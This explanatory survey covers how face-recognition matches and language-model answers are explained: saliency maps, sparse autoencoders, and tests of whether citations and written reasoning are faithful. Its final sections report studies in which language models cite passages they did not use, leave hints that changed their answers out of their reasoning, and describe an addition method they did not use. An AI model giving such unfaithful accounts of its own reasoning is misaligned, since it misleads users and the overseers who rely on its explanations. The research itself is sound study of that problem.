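The thresholds were 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so on average the edited pictures still matched the originals comfortably. Changing one of these concepts alone usually did not break a match.

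Rot and colleagues conclude that the edits did not affect the other components, because the number of active components usually fell by only about one. This conclusion seems too generous, since the count does not measure whether the remaining components changed in strength or whether some replaced others. A similarity of 0.73 means that the embedding turned by 43 degrees, which is a lot for one component out of more than 900.

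### Short lists and complete lists

Seven of the eight named components for AdaFace came from an autoencoder that used about 941 components for each photograph. The autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings almost perfectly, but the resulting explanation would be longer than the 512 coordinates it was meant to replace.

Todorov and colleagues' autoencoders, by contrast, have 8,192 components but use only about 32 for each photograph, which is few enough to read. They are less accurate, however. The rebuilt embedding has a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 to the original, depending on the network. A similarity of 0.77 corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees, not much less than the 45 degrees that Leroy and colleagues' average implies between the embeddings of two photographs of the same person.

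They also automated the naming. To find a component for baldness, for example, they proceed as follows:

1. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, scores the training photographs against phrases such as "bald person" and "thick hair". The program keeps the 1,024 that fit baldness best and the 1,024 that fit it worst.
2. For each component, the program subtracts the share of the second group that activates it from the share of the first group that does, and keeps the ten components with the largest differences.
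3. It takes the 10,000 photographs that activate each of these components most strongly, using only one per person, and discards the component unless CLIP judges at least 80% of them to be bald.

Todorov and colleagues then added some of the "bald" direction to other people's embeddings and used a separate program to turn the results back into pictures. CLIP, using phrases not used in the search, scored these pictures as balder for all four networks. So the direction does carry information about baldness, at least as measured by CLIP.

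They also tested how such changes affect matches. They pushed one embedding of each pair along each of the 8,192 directions in turn, by a distance equal to the embedding's length. No direction raised the share of missed matches by more than 0.50 percentage points.

This result is less surprising given the geometry. If the direction is at right angles to both embeddings, such a push divides their similarity by about 1.4, so a pair at 0.70 would fall to about 0.50 and still match. The result therefore shows only that no single component can usually undo a match, not that the components are irrelevant to matching. The test also counted only lost matches, not how often a push would make two different people match.

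### How much of a match the names cover

Neither autoencoder study expresses a match score as a sum of named concepts. We can estimate how much of the score such a sum would account for by splitting each embedding into the part the autoencoder reconstructs and a remainder.

Suppose the rebuilt part has a similarity of 0.8 to the original, in the middle of Todorov and colleagues' range. It then accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the embedding's squared length, and the remainder for 36%. If we ignore any overlap between one photograph's rebuilt part and the other's remainder, the similarity of two photographs is

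0.64 × (similarity of the rebuilt parts) + 0.36 × (similarity of the remainders).

For an easy pair, with similarities of 0.75 for the rebuilt parts and 0.6 for the remainders, the sum is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. The rebuilt parts alone would have been enough to pass a threshold of 0.25. For a harder pair, with 0.3 for both, the sum is 0.19 + 0.11 = 0.30. The gate still outputs a match, but only because of the remainders, which the list of components leaves out. People are most likely to want an explanation for hard pairs.

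The 64% is also an upper limit on what the named components cover, because it includes every active component, named or not. The components' directions are not quite at right angles, so a component in one photograph can add to the similarity through a different component in the other. With 32 components in each photograph, there are 1,024 pairwise products.

Rot and colleagues wanted concepts that would generalize across people, so they set aside components that only one person's photographs activated. This is reasonable for studying the network, but an explanation made of the concepts "bald man" and "beard" would fit thousands of travellers equally well.

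## Explaining a face match after the fact

A border agency that already runs a face recognition network can't easily replace it with one that compares named features, but it can add a separate program that explains matches after they are made. Such programs usually draw a saliency map, which marks the regions of a photograph that most affected the network's output.

Researchers first made saliency maps for classifiers, which name the object in a single picture. If a classifier's output is "dog", a program can look for the pixels that raised that score. A face matcher has no such score for a traveller. Its output depends on the embeddings of two photographs and on a threshold. The traveller's photograph might therefore match one picture mainly because of the eyes and another mainly because of the mouth.

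In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2023) expect an explanation to mark regions on both photographs. These should be the regions the network found similar if it reports a match, and the regions it found dissimilar if it doesn't.

### Covering parts of the face

Their method, CorrRISE, needs only the network's outputs:

1. The program makes a mask that darkens ten randomly placed squares by random amounts. Each square is 30 pixels wide, on a photograph 112 pixels wide.
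2. It applies the mask to the first photograph, leaves the second alone, and records their similarity.
3. It repeats this with 500 different masks.
4. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between how visible the masks left that pixel and how high the similarity was. A positive correlation marks the pixel as similar and a negative one as dissimilar.
5. It does the same for the second photograph.

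The program masks one photograph at a time because a network may match two different people if both have the same mask.

For a small example, suppose an airport gate reports a match at any similarity above 0.40. A program covers a traveller's left eye, right eye and mouth in every combination and gets these invented similarities to her passport photograph:

| Eyes visible | Mouth visible | Mouth covered |
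|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Left only | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Right only | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If the program covers only one part at a time, hiding either eye lowers the similarity by 0.02, because the other eye supplies much the same information. Hiding the mouth lowers it by 0.10, so the map would mark the mouth as most important.

CorrRISE uses many combinations of visible and hidden features instead. Over the eight combinations in the table, the similarity averages 0.54 with the left eye visible and 0.39 with it hidden. For the mouth, the averages are 0.515 and 0.415. The correlation between visibility and similarity is 0.56 for each eye and 0.37 for the mouth, so the eyes now rank above the mouth.

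Both maps correctly show what the programs measured, but neither shows what was enough for the match. In these eight pictures, one visible eye keeps the similarity above 0.40 whatever the program does to the other two parts, so each eye is a sufficient reason for the match. The only way to undo the match is to cover both eyes.

Covering methods are slow. *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification* (2022) describes another one, xFace. When Ozturk and colleagues tested it, xFace needed 2,260 runs of the network and about a minute on an ordinary processor to produce one map.

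Covered faces also differ from the photographs that the network normally processes. Zhang and Günther warn that the sharp edges of black squares may themselves affect the output. Blurring avoids these edges but may remove too little information, because modern networks work well on blurred pictures.

### Sending gradients back to the pixels

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes very slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, and a program can carry the same calculation back to the pixels. One backward pass gives the gradient of the similarity for every pixel, so this method is much faster than covering parts of the image.

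But the effect of a tiny change does not always predict the effect of a large one. The node in the previous section had an output and a gradient of 0 when its third input was 0.1, but raising that input to 0.4 would have raised the output to 0.55. Gradients can also fluctuate sharply over small changes in the input, which makes the maps noisy.

*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) tries to make the maps more useful by separating the embedding coordinates that favour a match from those that oppose it, given the system's threshold. Its method, xSSAB, calculates a gradient map for each group.

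Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, go further and make a map for every coordinate. Their method, FGGB, works as follows:

1. For each of the 512 coordinates, calculate its gradient for every pixel.
2. Ignore the signs and rescale each map to the same overall size, so that coordinates with very small gradients still count.
3. Multiply each map by the coordinate's term in the similarity, minus an equal share of the threshold.
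4. Add the maps. Positive pixels form the similarity map and negative ones the dissimilarity map.

The multipliers in the third step add up to the similarity minus the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a coordinate counts towards a match if its term is above 0.25/512, or about 0.0005.

A weakness of this design is that the map depends on the network's axes, which are largely arbitrary. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and each determines one of two coordinates. The two embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.2. The similarity's terms are 0.6 and 0, so the first pixel gets +0.5 and the second −0.1. If a developer rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the similarity is still 0.6, but each coordinate now depends on both pixels, and each pixel gets +0.28. The map now counts the second pixel as evidence for the match instead of against it, although both networks give the same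 similarity for every pair. Covering methods don't have this problem because they use only the similarity.

Zhang and Günther's method, FAME, also works with the whole similarity. It uses gradients to decide how to alter the photograph:

1. Calculate the gradient of the similarity and change the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it. No pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range in one step.
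2. Repeat this 500 times.
3. Subtract the original photograph from the altered one, ignore the signs, and blur the result.

The areas that changed most are brightest on the map. To make a dissimilarity map, the program raises the similarity instead. Zhang and Günther doubt that such maps always make sense, since it is hard to say which parts of two different people's faces should be most dissimilar.

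FAME needs no threshold, so its map would be the same at a strict gate as at a lenient one. The map therefore explains the similarity score rather than the decision to open the gate. Zhang and Günther adapted FAME from a method for attacking networks with small changes to a picture, so the map may mark places where subtle pixel changes affect the score but where an officer might not notice any feature.

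### Combining activation maps

Class activation mapping uses the grid of numbers near the end of a network. At each position in the grid, a program weights the numbers by how they affect the output and adds them up. It then stretches the resulting small map over the photograph. Grad-CAM, a popular version, gets the weights from gradients.

The stretching assumes that each position describes the pixels beneath it, but FAME's tests showed that this is often false in deep face networks. Grad-CAM also averages its weights over all positions. This suits networks that average their grid before the final step, which face networks generally don't do.

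*Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (Shadman, Hou and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the overlap between maps for similar-looking people. The researchers further trained an existing face network to name 530 people from 43,148 photographs, and it correctly identified the person in 96.33% of the test photographs. To explain an output, their program draws activation maps for the five most probable people, multiplies the chosen person's map by a scaling factor, and subtracts the other four. It then applies an exponential function to the differences to produce the final map.

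Suppose the forehead scores 0.9 in the chosen person's map and 0.8 in each of the other four people's maps, while the left cheek scores 0.6 and 0.1. With a scaling factor of 5, the forehead gets 4.5 − 3.2 = 1.3 and the cheek gets 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6. The cheek ranks higher in the new map because it better distinguishes the chosen person, whereas the forehead would rank higher in an ordinary map even though it supports all five people almost equally. Watson similarly left evidence that supported two candidates equally out of its evidence profile.

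This method explains a choice among 530 known people. An airport gate compares two photographs of someone who was probably not in the training data, so it has no list of people whose maps a program could subtract.

### Deleting and inserting the marked pixels

The usual test, deletion, removes pixels in order of importance on the map, starting with the most important. If the map is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The deletion score is roughly the average accuracy as the share of removed pixels goes from none to all, so lower is better. The insertion test starts with a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so higher is better.

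Zhang and Günther ran both tests on three sets of photographs, with networks of 18, 50 and 101 layers. These are some results for the largest network:

| Method | Sunglasses: deletion / insertion | Profile view: deletion / insertion | Distant camera: deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 / 77.9 | 74.9 / 85.2 | 54.5 / 54.4 |
| Grad-CAM with separate weights for each position | 60.4 / 90.1 | 59.3 / 94.4 | 52.4 / 59.5 |
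| CorrRISE | 58.4 / 91.2 | 56.3 / 96.1 | 51.4 / 58.8 |
| FGGB | 58.1 / 83.7 | 58.7 / 90.9 | 52.2 / 57.9 |
| FAME | 56.1 / 92.1 | 55.8 / 96.2 | 52.7 / 60.2 |

FAME did best on faces with sunglasses and faces in profile, though its lead over CorrRISE was small. On photographs from a distant camera, three other methods had better deletion scores than FAME. On plain frontal faces in the sunglasses set, all the methods had deletion scores of about 50.6, so these scores could not be used to rank them.

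The details of the test can matter more than the choice of method. In Lu and colleagues' first paper, xFace had a deletion score of 35.2 on LFW, a standard test set of face photographs from the web, and CorrRISE had 23.3. In their second, which blurred every map before testing, xFace had 25.7 and CorrRISE 24.5, and the gap shrank from about 12 points to about one. The papers used slightly different networks, so the blurring may not account for all of the change.

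Ozturk and colleagues measured the change in similarity instead of accuracy. As a baseline, marking pixels at random scored 65.8 on both the deletion and insertion tests. On the same network, xSSAB had a much better deletion score of 48.1, but its insertion score of 66.0 was about the same as random. xFace scored 28.2 on deletion and 78.7 on insertion.

Shadman and colleagues compared their maps with random regions. When they removed the top 20% of each map, the network changed its answer for 51% of the photographs, compared with 30% for random regions. When they kept only that 20%, the answer changed for 58%, compared with 80% for random regions. So the maps identify regions that affect the network's answer. But the experiment didn't include ordinary activation maps, so it doesn't show that the new maps are more faithful.

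Deletion tests also alter a photograph in much the same way as covering methods. A method that looks for pixels whose removal lowers the similarity therefore has an advantage in these tests, which also remove pixels, even if the network behaves differently on intact faces.

### A known answer and a scrambled network

It would be better to know in advance which pixels a map should mark. The "inpainting game", which Williford, May and Byrne introduced in 2020 and Shadman and colleagues describe briefly, makes this possible. It uses three pictures: a probe, another photograph of the same person (the mate), and a nonmate. An editing program makes the nonmate by repainting one region of a face, such as the nose, so that the network treats the result as someone else. Only that region differs between the two versions, so it must account for any difference in how well they match the probe, and a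 good map should mark it.

Lu and colleagues object to explaining faces in groups of three, because a real system decides whether each pair matches independently. A method could be good at finding what separates a mate from a nonmate and still explain a single match badly. The game is still valuable because it has a right answer, which deletion tests lack.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced another check, in which they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned. A program could produce convincing maps for faces just by marking the middle of every photograph.

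CorrRISE passes this check. Its maps became meaningless on a network with random weights, although Lu and colleagues judged this only by eye. The result is unsurprising because CorrRISE calculates its maps entirely from the network's outputs. The papers on FGGB and SDD (Shadman and colleagues' method) report no such check, and neither does the main text of the FAME paper.

*When, Where, and Why* (2026) reports results from the randomisation check for a language model that analyses faces in videos. Agreement between the model's explanations before and after randomisation fell from 1.0 to between −0.12 and −0.22. The paper also reports that blurring the regions marked by the explanations changed the model's output more often than blurring random regions. The second result is stronger evidence, because randomisation can show that a map depends on the learned weights but not that it marks the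 right place.

### A place on the face is not a property

Even a correct map, like the terms of a patch-based network, shows only which parts of the image mattered. Suppose that covering a traveller's nose breaks a match. The cover hides the nose's shape, its skin colour and the shadow beside it together, so the similarity would fall by the same amount whichever of these had mattered. Two travellers could get identical maps even if one matched because of an unusual nose and the other because both her photographs were lit from the left.

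To separate these properties, a program would have to change one without changing the others, for example the lighting but not the nose. Rot and colleagues did this when they removed beards and glasses from photographs. Such edits are harder to make than covering a square, and someone has to decide which properties to test.

### What a patch-based network costs

Ozturk and colleagues' patch network doesn't need a separate program to show where its score came from, because the score is already a sum over pairs of patches. We can group the pairs by the patch of the traveller's photograph they involve. If *fᵢ* is the embedding of patch *i*, *F* the average over her photograph and *G* the average over the passport photograph, then

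similarity = the sum over all 33 patches of *fᵢ* · *G* / (33 × length of *F* × length of *G*).

That gives one exact contribution per patch, which a program can draw as a map. Removing a patch would not lower the similarity by exactly its contribution, because *F* would change too.

The cost in accuracy is small. These are averages over seven test sets for networks that Ozturk and colleagues trained on the same photographs:

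| Network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard whole-face network (ArcFace) | 95.09% |
| BagNet-17, an older design with small patches | 91.06% |
| BagNet-33, the same design with larger patches | 92.75% |
| New network with 28-pixel patches | 95.07% |
| New network with 56-pixel patches | 95.46% |

Results on individual test sets varied around the average. The network with 28-pixel patches was about one percentage point worse than ArcFace on one of the two sets that test changes in lighting and facial hair, and slightly better on the other.

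The larger drawback is computing time. Training the patch network took 81 hours with 28-pixel patches and 49 hours with 56-pixel patches, compared with 17 hours for ArcFace on the same hardware. Comparing two photographs took 0.29 seconds with the smaller patches and 0.21 with the larger ones, compared with 0.11 for ArcFace. But an explanation from xFace would add a minute to each ArcFace comparison, so the patch network is much faster for anyone who wants every match explained.

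In a separate experiment, a network that processed only the central 56-by-56-pixel square of each photograph, a quarter of its area, had an average accuracy of 94.41%. Different parts of a face evidently carry much of the same information. This would explain why small regions work so well, and it means that covering one part may hardly change the similarity.

The patch map can still mislead an officer into assuming that a bright patch over an eye matched the eye in the other photograph. In pairs of LFW photographs of the same person, only 46% of patches were most similar to the patch in the same position, and this fell to 20% when one photograph was frontal and the other a profile. To check what the bright patch matched, the officer would need to see which patches of the passport photograph supplied most of its contribution.

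### Explanations in words

Many people would find a sentence easier to use than a coloured map. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses small language models to describe a table of how much each area of the face contributed to the similarity. A reader can check the description against the table for errors the language model may have introduced. But the description can't be more faithful to the face recognition network than the method that produced the table.

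Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can describe two faces without any such table. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok-4 to explain the outputs of AdaFace, a dedicated face matcher. GPT-4o pointed to features such as the eyebrows, the bridge of the nose and the jawline. Grok-4 also did well, but Gemini gave no meaningful explanations.

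GPT-4o corrected some of AdaFace's mistakes. This makes it useful as a second opinion, but it also shows that GPT-4o was making its own comparison. Even when the two agree, GPT-4o's reasons may be unrelated to AdaFace's calculation. An explanation of a wrong match would have to include the reason AdaFace got it wrong.

*VerLM* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to give both short and detailed explanations of face comparisons. A language model wrote the training examples from captions of the photographs, and people checked them. This should teach the model to describe differences that people can see, but it doesn't teach it to report what a matcher used, because that information wasn't in the captions or available to the people who checked the examples.

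Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, had multimodal models do the matching as well. Four models each gave a similarity score and a written justification for 200,000 pairs of LFW photographs, half of them of the same person. These are the results for the best of the four, Gemma, and for MagFace, a dedicated matcher:

| Measure | Gemma | MagFace |
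|---|---|---|
| Error rate when false matches and misses are equally common | 1.30% | 5.57% |
| True matches missed when 0.1% of different people match | 6.88% | 6.12% |
| True matches missed when 0.01% of different people match | 21.38% | 6.20% |

Gemma seems far better on the first row, but MagFace's result there is surprisingly poor. Lu and colleagues report that MagFace was 99.83% accurate in their tests on LFW. In the new experiment, its misses barely changed when the limit on false matches became ten times stricter. This suggests that about 6% of the same-person pairs failed for some other reason, perhaps because the cropping program picked the wrong face in a crowded photograph. Gemma received the uncropped pictures. Gemma was much worse at the very low false-match rates that a gate or a police search needs, partly because it mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05.

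The written justifications were fluent even when the answer was wrong. Given photos of two different people, Gemma gave a similarity of 0.92 and described the eyes, nose and mouth as nearly identical. Estrada-Real and colleagues note that the text was specific and fitted both the photos and the score. The two people did look alike, so the description was accurate even though Gemma wrongly concluded that they were the same person.

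Other justifications helped to reveal a mistake. Another model, InternVL3, failed to match two photographs of the same person. Its justification was that one face was male and the other female. One photograph also contained a second person, whose face may have caused the error. Anyone looking at the photographs could have noticed that the description didn't fit.

Estrada-Real and colleagues also gave a third model the scores of two others, sometimes with the justifications and the pictures. The best error rate with the pictures and scores was 1.08%, and adding the justifications only lowered it to 1.06%. The justifications could still matter in particular cases, such as one where Gemma overruled two other models after noticing that they had compared the wrong people.

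The researchers judged selected justifications on whether they referred to visible features, were specific, compared the two faces, expressed suitable uncertainty and avoided inventing details. These qualities are useful, but a justification could have all five without naming anything that affected the score. Researchers could test for this by editing the named feature and running the same matcher again. If a justification cites the nose and changing the nose doesn't change the score, the explanation is probably not faithful.

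### After a police search

A police search has no claimed identity to check, so a program compares one picture, often from a security camera, with every photograph in a collection and returns the closest candidates. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) treats this as a separate problem and proposes a similarity map for each of the top candidates.

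A ranked list of matches always has someone at the top, even if the person in the picture isn't in the collection. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a search of a million photographs would find about 100 wrong people above the threshold on average. The search selects people whose faces get high similarity scores from the network, so the maps explaining these false matches may look convincing too. In two false matches that Lu and colleagues examined, CorrRISE marked the nose and mouth as similar and found no strongly dissimilar region, so an investigator would have seen no warning in the maps.

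Estrada-Real and colleagues note several documented cases in which investigators relied on face recognition alone and identified the wrong person as a criminal. The European Union's AI Act responds to this risk by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their outputs, and to have human oversight that takes account of people's tendency to trust machines too much. For some searches, competent people must also verify the result separately. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

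In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey police investigating an armed robbery had sent security camera footage to New York, where a face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out from sets of photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, including the software's error rates, any edits to the picture and the full list of candidates. A New Jersey appeals court ruled that he was entitled to information about the software and the collection it had searched, because it was relevant to whether the identification was reliable.

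A defence lawyer could use these records without understanding the network. The candidate list would show whether someone else had scored almost as high as Arteaga, and the original picture would show whether an analyst had altered the face before the search.

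## Language models: explanations written by the system itself

GPT-4o gave reasons for AdaFace's matches without access to AdaFace's calculation. More often, people ask a language model to explain its own answers. Language models now answer the kinds of questions that IBM built Watson to answer, and they can give a fluent reason for any answer.

A language model is a deep neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adds it to the text and repeats the process. As with a face recognition network, its node equations describe its computation accurately but are too long to be useful. But its output is text, so a user can ask it to explain an answer. It generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, one token at a time, without a record like the one MYCIN's explanation program read to find which rules had fired.

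### Citations and written reasoning

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages about the question and adds them to the model's input. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe three ways of producing citations:

1. The model answers without any passages, and a program then searches for sources that support the answer.
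2. The model answers from a text that includes the passages, but a second search supplies the citations.
3. The model writes citation markers as part of an answer based on the passages.

A search run after the model has answered can't show what produced the answer. Citations the model writes along with its answer could be faithful, but nothing guarantees this.

Reasons that a language model gives after its answer cannot have affected that answer. Reasoning that it writes first, which researchers call a chain of thought, can affect the answer because it becomes part of the input from which the model predicts it. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding them for correct answers.

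### Correct citations and faithful citations

Watson ranked candidate answers by a sum that included each passage's score, so a program could remove a passage and recalculate. A language model has no separate term for each passage, and it can also draw on facts it learned in training (its parametric memory).

Suppose a model is given the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974" and asked who was pardoned that day. It answers "Richard Nixon" and cites the passage. It may have taken the name from the passage, or it may have produced the name from memory and then attached a matching passage, and the output would be the same either way.

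Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful only if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a source that fits the answer.

A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to check a fact about Nixon. Faithfulness matters more to a hospital that updates its dosage guidelines and expects the model's answers to change with them. A model that answers from memory could give the old dose while citing the new guideline.

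### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to another passage, and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information, so if the model cited the altered passage, it was probably just matching words.

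When the new answer repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if that passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had cited it for something else, and 12% if it was a random passage.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, warn that such figures can mislead without a control, because a model may cite the altered passage for other reasons. They repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracted the citations that appeared with nothing planted. For relevant but uncited passages, the planted words led the model to cite the passage in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Both the model and the stricter counting were new, so it is hard to tell how much each lowered the figure.

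In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. This shows how weakly the citation depended on its source, although the summary also mentioned the Joker, so the added words gave the summary some support for the claim. The test also can't show whether the answer came from the article on Ledger or from memory.

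Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points.

### Changing the fact in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer itself came from by changing facts in the passages. If a model's answer contained a number that also appeared in the passages, such as a year, their program replaced that number throughout the passages and reran the question. The model had used the passages if it gave the new number, and its memory if it repeated the old one.

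| Model | Weights | Answers from memory | Citations on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

When the four larger models answered from memory, they nearly always cited a source, although no passage still contained the number they gave. The rates also depend on how far the program moved the date. For the Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years.

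In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the year from the passage, added the year from its memory, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. Such an answer is more useful than a bare citation because it shows the user that the passage and the model's memory conflict.

Developers often check citations with a second model that judges whether a passage supports a claim. In this experiment, that check did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. But their program had removed the original number from every passage, so the checker also seems to have missed plain contradictions.

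A deeper difficulty with the test is that the model's memory and the passages usually agree. For 220 of its answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the right number without any passages. In 191 of these cases, it followed the altered passage. Changing the passage therefore changed the answer, but removing it might not have. Ben's loan refusal was similar, because either of two reasons was enough. Whether such a citation is faithful depends on whether we think the test should be changing the passage or removing it.

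### What makes a model add a citation

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B add citations. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation bracket.

The decision relied heavily on whether the name in the question, "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss made the components involved in citing 20% stronger, which produced more than 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

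This suggests that a model can choose what to cite while it works out the answer, instead of basing the citation on the answer. However, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could cite correctly just by matching the name. Documents about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test written reasoning by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They biased models towards certain answers, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or by giving worked examples in which the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the cause.

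In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning included an acknowledgment of the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor thought that option was correct and a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation.

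Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. According to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young also used a second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
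|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is over 40 percentage points. A phrase search counts any mention of him, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning relied on his opinion. Reasoning that mentions the professor but gives chemistry as the basis for the answer would pass the phrase search but might fail Claude's check.

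DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model had become more faithful.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint. Even when the reasoning acknowledges a hint, the rest of it could be unfaithful, because the test checks only that one influence.

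### How a model adds 36 and 59

For a few simple tasks, researchers have compared a model's explanation with the computation inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the network with 30 million components, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how the components affected one another for a given input. They checked the results by suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in the original model.

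Researchers found that a language model computes a sum such as 36 + 59 along parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the total. Another finds the last digit from something like a memorized table, in which 6 and 9 give 5. If the first route puts the total between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

But when someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This explanation is not faithful to the routes that Lindsey and colleagues found, although the method is correct and most people would believe the explanation. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts by people who carry digits, but learned to add by predicting the answers to many sums.

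Their traces gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even those captured a small part of the computation. But studies of other models have also found methods of adding unlike the one taught at school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices using what they call the "Clock" algorithm.

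Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes a model that works out several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10. The last remainder is the final digit of the answer, 14.

### Which internal states a model can report

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested which parts of a model's computation can affect what it reports. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens calculates which change to the network's internal values would make that word more likely, now or later in the text. It uses gradients, as some saliency maps do, but averages them over 1,000 texts. The lens can then be applied to one internal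 state to list the words that such a state tends to lead to.

For the input "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", although that word was in neither the input nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They also asked the model to think of a sport and name it. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby instead.

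They also divided the internal pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. The readable part typically made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation. When they replaced this part with another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. So what a model can report seems to depend on a small part of what it represents.

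An experiment on line length shows why this matters for explanations. When the model continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the new line in about the right place. This requires some measure of length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed this answer to 65, but the same replacement had no effect on where the model broke the line.

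A model could therefore report the line's length correctly without using the values it used to place the break. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar result for a Spanish passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

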